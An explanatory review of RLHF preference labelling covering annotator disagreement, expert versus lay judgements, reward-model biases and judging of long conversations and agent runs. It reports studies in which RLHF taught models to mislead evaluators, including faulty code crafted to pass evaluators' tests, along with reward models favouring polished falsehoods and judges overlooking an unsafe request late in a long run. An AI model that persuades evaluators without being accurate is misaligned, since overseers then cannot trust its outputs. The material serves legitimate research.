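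They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinions of the same answers differ. The technique could also matter for expert annotators. If all the candidate answers to the tacrolimus question told the pharmacist to continue the drug as usual, even a panel of only pharmacists could not teach the reward model anything better.

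### Why annotators disagree

Most disagreement between annotators may have little to do with demographics. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They set aside cases where everyone's preference was slight and found that annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disputed pairs and identified likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

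| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |

The researchers inferred the causes from the text rather than asking the annotators for their reasons. A preference for long answers might vary with age or nationality, so the table doesn't rule out demographic effects. But it suggests that a developer could recruit a perfectly representative panel and still see most of the same disagreements.

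Two rows apply directly to demanding users. An explanation of Schrödinger's cat that suits a physics student may baffle someone who has only overheard the phrase, and annotators can't tell who is asking unless the request makes it clear. Disagreement over errors is different because some annotators may have noticed a mistake that others missed. A split vote on the two tacrolimus answers would probably belong in the row on errors.

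Reward models' scores tend not to reflect these divisions. If annotators split evenly between two answers, the answers should get similar scores. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested reward models on new pairs, the gap between the scores was about as large where people had disagreed as where they had agreed, even for models trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice.

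*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in one widely used reward model. Its scores correlated with human preferences at 0.80 when a request had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 when several answers were valid. The test covered just 150 pairs, and the human preferences were three annotators' estimates of how ten people would vote.

### Labels without a stable preference

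Some annotators give the same answer different ratings. For *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched the PRISM data for people who had rated the same answer to the same request more than once. One participant typed "Hello" three times, received the same greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. PRISM's tasks took about 70 minutes on average, so this was probably not a gradual change of mind. However, participants saw up to four answers side by side, so the other answers may have affected how they rated the greeting.

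The researchers found similar reversals in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17 per cent of cases. One person gave the maximum rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to the same request in different words.

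When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests. This was because inconsistent annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, so their answers did not cancel out as random noise would. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in consistency. If these labels are typical, some of the differences that researchers treat as preferences may be chance effects of wording or mood.

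But consistency is an imperfect sign of good judgement. A person who rates nearly every request as extremely harmful will look consistent, because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to differ. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore leave the most easily alarmed ones as well as the most careful. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also studied ratings of single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers.

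### Reward models that represent more than one view

If annotators really differ, a developer can try to preserve their differences in the reward model instead of averaging them away. The simplest approach is to train a separate model for each group and let the models vote. Lerner and colleagues did this with their fairness classifiers, giving each group's classifier an equal vote regardless of how many labels the group had supplied. Compared with a single classifier trained on all the labels, this raised accuracy from 56.5 to 60.5 per cent for non-White annotators and from 63.0 to 68.4 per cent for White annotators. Since White annotators, the larger group, gained at least as much, the improvement may come more from combining several classifiers, which often helps by itself, than from giving small groups more weight.

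A second approach records how much people differ without assigning them to groups. Instead of a single score, the model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built gives each answer an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is large when the answer divides people. It learns these numbers in four steps:

1. The model reads the request and both answers, and predicts μ and σ for each answer.
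2. It calculates how the difference between the two scores should vary from person to person. The average difference is μ(A) − μ(B), and its standard deviation is √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)). The correlation ρ allows for the fact that people tend to judge similar answers alike. During training, the researchers estimate it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.
3. It turns this distribution into predicted votes. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference.
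4. Training adjusts the model until the predicted votes are as close as possible to the annotators' actual votes.

In two invented pairs, answer A leads answer B by an average of 0.4, and the correlation is zero. In the first pair, the standard deviation is 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B. In the second, it is 0.3 for both.

| Predicted vote | Divisive pair | Uncontroversial pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers A | 23% | under 1% |
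| Slightly prefers A | 24% | 40% |
| Tie | 25% | 58% |
| Slightly prefers B | 17% | 2% |
| Strongly prefers B | 10% | under 1% |

An ordinary reward model that gave A a lead of 0.4 would treat the two pairs the same. With the extra information, a developer could set the divisive pair aside or show it to more people.

On MultiPref, the new model and an ordinary one both predicted annotators' choices with 66 per cent accuracy, but the new model was better at identifying divisive pairs. Given one pair on which people disagreed and one on which they agreed, it identified the divisive pair about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the ordinary model and 50 per cent for guessing. The model can't predict which annotators prefer which answer, however. It might flag the tacrolimus answers as divisive, but it can't show that the pharmacists all prefer the same one.

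A third approach gives each user a reward model, or a personal adjustment to a shared one. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this would serve people with unusual preferences without making answers worse for anyone else. Experts could get technical depth and exact terms, while beginners got plainer explanations. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in their existing views or help a model manipulate them, and would keep the same safety rules for everybody. Medical facts need similar protection, since a patient's taste for reassurance shouldn't change the advice about a drug interaction. Someone who uses a chat model twice a year would also provide very little data for personalisation.

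Current reward models often fail to pick the answer that fits a request, even when users spell out what they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 tasks. For each task, AI models wrote four answers in different styles, then four versions of the request, each designed to make a different answer the best fit. For example, one version of a request about armed robbery called for a precise legal definition, and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers. The best reward model preferred the fitting answer in 70 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing. When the models had to choose among all four answers, the top score was 49 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing.

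Each request indicated which answer was right for it, so irreconcilable tastes can't explain these low scores. AI models generated the requests and styles, so real users' preferences might be easier or harder to follow. But real users leave out much of what they want, and a reward model that misses a clear request for a legal definition is unlikely to infer that a question with no context comes from a lawyer.

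### Would matching demographics match demanding users?

If one adult in a thousand were a pharmacist, a representative panel the size of Community Alignment's would include only three or four. Education is the closest demographic substitute for expertise, and it had some of the largest effects on the fairness judgements. But recruiting more graduates would mostly add people trained in other fields, such as accounting or history.

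Demographic groups are also too varied for membership to reveal much about one person's judgement. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity among people of the same gender, race or political leaning, and found scores from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There is little sign that demographics can identify skilled judges either. The characteristics that Ghafouri and colleagues examined hardly predicted consistency, which is itself only a rough indication of skill.

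Researchers could use existing data to partly test whether frequent users of language models rate responses differently from occasional users. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants about their experience with language models. About 28 per cent said they were very familiar with them, and 7 per cent reported using one every day. The main analyses compared people by characteristics such as gender, age and region, but the published data would also allow a comparison by frequency of use. The test would be limited because the answers date from late 2023, the researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns, with none comparable to the novelist's three hundred messages.

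Most demographic effects are modest, but that is a poor guide to how much expertise would change the labels. People of different ages or politics often disagree about questions where neither side is wrong, whereas an annotator who picks the dangerous tacrolimus answer is missing a fact.

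## What happens when annotators judge work beyond their expertise?

An annotator who can't tell which answer is right still has to choose one. Most will go by what they can see, such as how thorough an answer looks, how confident it sounds and whether it cites sources. These clues often work, because people who know a subject tend to write about it in detail. But a preference label records only the choice, so an answer that only looked right counts as much as a correct one. The reward model learns whatever the chosen answers have in common, and training then makes the chat model produce more of it.

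### From a missed error to a habit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary annotators notice the dangerous advice in tacrolimus answer A 30 per cent of the time and pharmacists notice it 90 per cent of the time. Everyone who notices it chooses B. Of those who miss it, 80 per cent choose A because it is longer and sounds more careful. Ordinary annotators therefore choose A 56 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8), and pharmacists choose it 8 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.8).

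| | Ordinary annotators' labels | Pharmacists' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 30% | 90% |
| Choose the dangerous answer | 56% | 8% |
| Score gap in favour of the dangerous answer | +0.24 | −2.44 |
| Share of dangerous answers after training | 62% | under 1% |

The last row assumes that the two answers start out equally likely and that the drift penalty β is 0.5.

Most annotators will choose the wrong answer, A, only if it also has something they like. If the two answers were equally well presented, annotators who missed the error would split evenly, and only 35 per cent of all annotators would choose A. The reward model would still score B higher, though by 0.62 instead of the 2.94 it would learn from pharmacists. At a 30 per cent detection rate, most annotators choose A once more than about 71 per cent of those who miss the error prefer it. At 90 per cent, A can't get a majority,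 however attractive it is.

When ordinary annotators usually miss an error, a majority vote makes it even less likely to be caught. If three annotators work independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the error, at least two will notice it only 22 per cent of the time, but at least one will notice it 66 per cent of the time. A developer who asked annotators to report errors and checked every report would catch far more than one who counted votes, but would also have to check false alarms.

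### Early evidence from 2022

In Anthropic's 2022 project, crowdworkers tended to favour responses containing dead links and agreed with the researchers 63 per cent of the time. Both findings were early signs of the problem.

Bai and colleagues also tested the resulting reward model on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had prepared. It chose the better answer 86 per cent of the time, while another group reported an average of 75 per cent for people. But it was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time preferring a sophisticated answer with misleading information to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, which was a question about how American presidential elections work, it strongly preferred an answer that said the Electoral College has 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270.

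Even an annotator who knew the right numbers might have disliked the alternative, which apologised and suggested a Google search. The researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, but the reward model had been trained only on answers written by AI models. The example therefore shows that this reward model could score a polished falsehood higher, but not how often its training had led it to do so.

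### Wrong answers that persuade

If annotators reward answers that look right, RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a small language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to decide which option was right. They could consult the story, but it was typically about 5,000 tokens long.

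In the second task, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could write their own tests and run the code. The evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and the researchers compared their verdicts with known correct answers.

| Task and reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
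|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after RLHF, but evaluators approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

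In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, which made evaluators depend more on those tests. In one example, evaluators found the fault more easily in the original model's program, which passed 58 per cent of the full set of tests, than in the trained model's program, which passed 27 per cent.

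However, the story results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that training had cut each story to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked the information the chat model needed to answer the question. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all, so it had no way to recognise a right answer.

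Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models enough of the story and using a newer chat model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer chat model but again provided too little of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found that training had also cut short about 30 per cent of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack information too.

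Even if the missing text was a mistake, it created an extreme case of the problem with uninformed annotators. The judge could not check the answers, and the chat model became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Real annotators usually know something about what they are judging, and the repeated experiment suggests that a better-informed judge can reward accuracy. The human evaluators probably lacked time more than knowledge, and Wen and colleagues did not compare people with different levels of skill. Their study is therefore better evidence about the difference in conditions than about the difference between ordinary annotators and experts.

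### Length, jargon and vagueness

Reward models also give credit for surface features that people don't particularly like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. For each feature, they compared the choices of four public reward models with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs.

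The reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. They chose the vaguer version in about 61 per cent of pairs, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. But they chose the version with lists 89.5 per cent of the time, about as often as people did.

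The training data offers a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the annotators who labelled that data had chosen that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. They may have been choosing better answers that happened to be more technical, since people rarely chose jargon when little else differed. A reward model could then have learned to reward the jargon itself. If so, hiring experts might not solve the problem. Experts might choose correct answers more consistently, but if those answers tend to be more technical, the experts' labels could teach the model an even stronger preference for jargon.

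Online workers judged length and jargon, and they may dislike technical terms that a pharmacist would want. The questions about vagueness concerned language-processing research, so Bharadwaj and two colleagues judged those pairs themselves. The vagueness results therefore come closest to a comparison with domain experts, although these experts were also testing their own hypothesis.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' preference for jargon, padding and vagueness by adding these features to answers that annotators had already rejected, then training the models to keep rejecting them. After training on all three features, the reward models chose the longer version 45.2 per cent of the time, the one with more jargon about 23 per cent and the vaguer one 38.5 per cent, with little loss on a general benchmark. The method needs no experts, but it only discourages features that the developer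 has thought of, and it doesn't teach the reward model expert knowledge, such as whether a patient should stop taking tacrolimus.

### Physicians, patients and other laypeople

Laypeople may see little difference between medical answers that physicians rate differently. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. The physicians gave ChatGPT the highest marks for accuracy and completeness and judged it least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. They trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate.

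The researchers nevertheless describe the two groups as "generally aligned". Both groups were small, and they answered different questions. Physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, while laypeople rated how trustworthy the advice was and how easy it was to understand and act on. Some of the difference may therefore come from the questions rather than from expertise.

Presentation can also affect experts. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists gave an AI answer higher marks than a human one for accuracy, terminology and completeness. The AI answer was about 290 words long and the human one about 55. The longer answer may have deserved the higher marks, but one pair of answers isn't enough to separate the effect of content from that of length.

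Separate ratings for procedure and facts make this confusion easier to see. Seven physicians assessed models' advice about type 2 diabetes for *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) and broadly agreed on how the models ranked. ERNIE Bot scored well for procedure because it gave direct, step-by-step instructions, but its facts were poor on safety-critical questions. A physician who could only pick the better answer would have had to combine those judgements, and a reward model trained on such choices might have learned to favour step-by-step instructions even when they were wrong.

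Laypeople can have good reasons to disagree with experts. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients gave physicians' written answers average scores of only 2.1 to 2.5 for trust, comprehension and emotional tone. Experts gave every one of these answers a perfect 5 for accuracy, style and precision, so the answers probably served as the standard for the others. An expert's approval isn't enough if the patient can't understand the answer. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* similarly found that patients often valued the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians who checked them found occasional errors, a few of them potentially harmful.

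On easier questions, expertise may make little difference. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) collected 695 choices from 49 healthcare professionals, again using medical questions from Reddit. The models answered most questions well enough that the professionals chose between them largely by personal taste. Paying experts to label such questions would add their taste to the data but little medical knowledge.

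### Emotional support, science and other fields

Experts also differ from laypeople in how they judge emotional support, where there are fewer facts to check. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) measured agreement about three qualities of supportive replies, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One layperson with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
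| Laypeople's average with experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the one for pairs of laypeople uses a different statistic. Still, individual laypeople agreed with one another much less than experts did, while their average was moderately close to the experts'. Much of the laypeople's disagreement therefore seems to have been noise that averaging removed. A developer who collects one label per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, can't average out the noise in any single comparison, although a reward model can average out some of it across many comparisons.

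Some mistakes go beyond noise and reverse the expert judgment. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48 per cent of conversations with replies that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The figure isn't an individual error rate, because the chance that at least one crowdworker makes this mistake rises with the number judging each conversation.

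Crowdworkers can also have trouble applying a specialist's categories. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how different groups coded texts from 14 published papers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, crowdworkers' agreement with the other human coders averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for language models. The tasks were classification, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

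*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of expertise in science. The researchers hired five people with postgraduate degrees, most of them computer scientists, to judge AI-written research reports. In the first experiment, these experts chose existing questions within or near their speciality. In the second, they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. An AI judge agreed with their overall preferences in 65.0 per cent of pairs of reports in the first experiment and 57.3 per cent in the second.

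Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge was closer to someone with general knowledge of a field than to a specialist. But the experiments had only 60 and 75 pairs, so chance could easily explain an eight-point gap. They also used different questions, and one of the systems that wrote the reports was different. The researchers then asked the experts to reconsider cases where they and the AI judge had disagreed about which passages were relevant. Experts judging topics near their speciality more often switched to the AI's view, while those judging their own topics more often called the difference subjective. If annotators can see a chat model's opinion, those who know less about the topic may be more likely to adopt it.

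A search found no study in which lawyers and laypeople judged the same legal answers. The closest evidence for code is Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which had no comparison group of more skilled programmers.

### Labellers who took no part in training

In a 2022 OpenAI test, separate from the reward-model test described in the first section, Ouyang and colleagues hired labellers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening tests. These new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, which might seem to show that preferences carry over well from one group to another.

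This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned its original labellers' quirks. Like the reward-model test, though, it is weak evidence about experts, because the new labellers came from the same two suppliers. The comparison was also easy, since GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions. Two groups that both prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3 could still disagree about which of two fluent medical answers is safe.

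The unscreened labellers agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did, 77.3 per cent of the time against 72.6 per cent. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of expertise, because people who all miss the same error will also agree.

### What annotators believe about the model

Some annotators know their subject but misjudge what the AI can do. This matters most when they compare actions, because a risky action may be sensible only if the system can carry it out reliably. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An annotator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. A car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.

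To test whether beliefs affect labels, the researchers showed one group of participants a video of the car driving well and another group a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new videos, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After the researchers removed participants who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people.

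People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: assuming no ties, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who had seen good driving about 65 per cent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis included only choices that participants said they were extremely confident about.

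Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent crossing a grid with a goal and a cliff. When the agent had a high rate of random moves, it did better if the simulated labeller knew this (an average return of −7.4) than if the labeller assumed it had perfect control (−8.5). But when the rate was low, the agent did better if the labeller wrongly assumed there were no random moves.

Something similar could happen when annotators compare the work of coding agents. An annotator who has rarely used one might prefer a plan that rewrites a whole program at once, while a skilled user who has seen such plans fail might prefer small steps with a test after each. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't involve language models. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about a system's known limits or regularly showing them its current behaviour. That would be much cheaper than hiring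 specialists, but labellers would have to understand how those limits apply to each comparison.

### Do expert labels produce better reward models?

The search found no controlled test of this. Such a test would train one reward model on experts' choices and another on laypeople's choices between the same answers, then check both against known errors.

Developers do use expert judgements in medicine. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes the reward model for AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations. The reward model's training data included 470 pairs of replies with human preferences and 2,184 with preferences from a language model. In some pairs, an expert's reply counted as better than AMIE's by default. Experts wrote shorter and more specific replies, so the developers first rewrote AMIE's in the same style. Without that step, the reward model could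 have learned to prefer short replies instead of good medicine. Since the developers did not compare these labels with laypeople's, we can't tell from AMIE's performance how much the experts added.

Some tests are also built from expert judgements. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), three general practitioners judged the accuracy, relevance and other qualities of answers to medical questions involving images. Developers can then measure how often a reward model makes the same choices. The test can show that a reward model fails on medical material, but not whether expert labels would fix it.

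The case for expert labels is strongest when an attractive answer contains a mistake that laypeople would struggle to notice, as in the tacrolimus example. It is weaker for easy questions and for qualities that depend on the reader, such as clarity. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more by having experts label questions where they are likely to catch mistakes laypeople would miss than by having them label a random sample.

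### When experts disagree

Even well-matched experts often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 American physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. The questions came from practising physicians, and the judges worked in the relevant speciality and didn't know which system had written each answer. OpenEvidence sent out the surveys. Two physicians judging the same pair of answers agreed between 74 and 77 per cent of the time, depending on which quality they were rating. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about as often, though their tasks were very different.

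Disagreement among experts limits how well any reward model can predict an individual expert. Suppose two experts agree on 75 per cent of pairs, ignoring ties. If experts are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, even a perfect reward model will match a given expert only 75 per cent of the time. If the majority favouring one answer is instead the same size on every pair, the limit is about 85 per cent. A reward model that scores 75 per cent against expert labels may therefore be at its limit or still have room to improve, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

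The right response depends on why the experts disagree. If one pharmacist noticed a drug interaction that another missed, a second look should settle the matter, and the developer should correct the label. But in Hwang and colleagues' study, the experts seemed to have different ideas of a good report. One cared most about relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to citations. Their overall rankings matched only 55 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent if cases where just one of them called a tie count as half a match. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study such disagreement instead of treating it as a fault in the data.

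Labels are easier to interpret when annotators are asked about one quality at a time. Hwang and colleagues found that the AI judge's coverage scores agreed with experts' overall preferences in about 25 per cent of pairs, but with experts' ratings of coverage in about 60 per cent. This supports Coyne's proposal to collect a separate label for each quality.

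## How do reward models fare in long sessions?

Even a label from the right expert usually concerns one reply in a short conversation, whereas a novelist may have exchanged three hundred messages with a chat model. To score the latest reply in that session, a reward model would have to process far more text than its training prepared it for and detect problems that no single message contains. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly since 2025 how well reward models handle long text. Much less is known about how well they detect problems that span many messages, and most of that evidence comes from studies of users rather than of reward models.

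### What the labelled conversations covered

Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models got worse as a conversation went on. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn and nearly constant after that. But a typical conversation had about four comparisons, so they had little data that could have revealed a later decline.

Most of their reward models could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and the last version could process 2,048. If the novelist's messages and the model's replies averaged 100 tokens each, the whole session would be about thirty times the smaller limit.

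The reward model received the conversation so far but learned to score only the final reply, and reinforcement learning rewarded the chat model for one reply at a time. Bai and colleagues hoped to train later on several turns at once, which would have required a second model to simulate the user.

Later datasets are similar. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that widely used preference data consists mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply.

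### Chat models lose track

Replies late in a long session often need correcting. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks, either with complete instructions at the start or with the details spread over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the details were spread out (a figure caption in the paper gives 35). The models became slightly less able to do the tasks and much less consistent. Once they went wrong, they tended not to recover.

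Models show a similar weakness on medical questions. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, presented the possible answers to clinical questions in stages instead of all at once. Across 17 models, this cut accuracy and the ability to resist wrong suggestions by up to 30 per cent on average, and by 65 per cent in some models. Models that first declined to choose an answer later switched to wrong suggestions about as readily as to right ones. A pharmacist who proposes two mistaken tacrolimus schedules in a row needs the model to reject the second as firmly as the first.

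The size of the problem depends on the model. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns and much worse in later ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the growing text fairly well. All four models are now old. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet less of the earlier conversation raised one of its scores from 42 to 48, still far below the 76 it scored when given everything in one turn.

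*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that could look up documents. Some did worse as soon as the question was split into clues across a conversation, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it in later turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. For some search methods, condensing the conversation into a single question eliminated the loss. This suggests that developers can fix at least part of the problem without new preference labels.

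### Reward models on long texts

A reward model can help correct mistakes late in a session only if it can recognise them. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative reward models, which are language models that read two answers and write a verdict. The models had to choose between answers to questions about a document or about a long chain of synthetic reasoning. With less than 1,000 tokens to read, most did well, and one was right almost every time on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than 50 per cent of the time, and they did not recover consistently at any length up to 128,000.

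The judges failed partly because they didn't follow instructions. With long inputs, they often ignored the required format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. One large model scored zero on the reasoning task with the longest inputs. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable verdicts.

The researchers then trained judges specifically for long inputs. To get reliable labels, they cut each long text down to the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the short version. They put the discarded text back and trained the judges on the full text. This raised one small model's average from 31.3 to 43.9 per cent, above the 40.9 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Random choice would score 37.5, because some tasks involved ranking three or four answers, so the small model was still only a little better than chance.

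In *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers came closer to the novelist's situation by using conversations instead of documents. Some chat systems handle very long conversations by keeping a running summary, or memory, and updating it after each turn. The researchers took dialogues that could run to hundreds of turns and made a faulty memory for each by skipping some updates. They then asked 13 language models to pick the better of two memories.

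Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 68 per cent of the dialogue cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 67 per cent. None of the other judges scored above 59 per cent, and guessing would score 50. The most telling cases were those in which both memories still led to a correct final answer. With one method of keeping the memory, all 13 judges scored below 50 per cent on these cases, partly because the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as wrong. With another method, which adds topic tags to each summary, Claude reached 84 per cent. Without such tags, a judge might approve a well-written chapter even though the model's memory no longer records a character's death, because the chapter doesn't mention that character.

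### Reward models on long agent runs

Agents produce the longest sessions, and researchers have compared judges on complete agent runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,171 pairs of runs in which an agent used tools to carry out a request. A panel of AI models decided which run in each pair was better, and people checked a sample of 291 pairs. The runs had between 2 and 64 turns, with a median of 9.

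| Turns in the run | Accuracy of language models used as judges | Accuracy of reward models that give a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

On the longest runs, scoring reward models were barely better than chance, while the language models did as well as they had on most shorter runs. The rows differ in more than length, since the shortest runs mostly tested whether an agent correctly refrained from using a tool, which was hard to judge for reasons unrelated to length.

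Wang and colleagues also sorted the pairs by total token count and report that several judges did worse than chance on pairs above 32,000 tokens. No single run was that long, so only pairs of unusually long runs could exceed that length, and the result is probably based on few cases.

The examples of mistakes are more informative than the averages. When a user changed the request halfway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original plan. Judges also rewarded agents for making unnecessary tool calls. If an agent did something unsafe at the end of a long and otherwise helpful run, judges often did not penalize it. In one test case, a user spends a long session fixing a hospital's tablet forms and then asks for a script to bypass a staff badge check. A judge that has just read thirty useful steps may treat the next one as equally acceptable. There were only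 51 safety pairs, but they give the clearest sign in these tests that a long history can affect how a judge rates the latest reply.

Judges also have trouble finding where a run first went wrong. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy dropped by 4 to 13 percentage points in judging individual steps and by 11 to 22 points in locating the first error. One version of Gemini that reasoned before answering stayed relatively stable.

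Imperfect judges are still useful. The best judge in Wang and colleagues' study was right about 70 per cent of the time. When it picked one of four runs on a separate test, the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1, half the improvement perfect choices would have brought. Better judges also seem to produce better agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ranked judges by their accuracy on runs by agents that operate smartphones, and the agents trained with those judges ranked in the same order.

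### How the better reply can add to the harm

A reward model could process every word of a long session correctly and still fail to detect the session's cumulative effect on the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a neighbour is spying on them, and that each sympathetic reply from a chat model multiplies the odds by 1.3. The user's estimate rises to about 6 per cent after one reply, 42 per cent after ten and 91 per cent after twenty, though no single reply adds more than 7 percentage points. An annotator who compares a warm, agreeable reply with a cooler, more doubtful one at any one turn sees only a small difference in risk, and may reasonably prefer the warmer reply.

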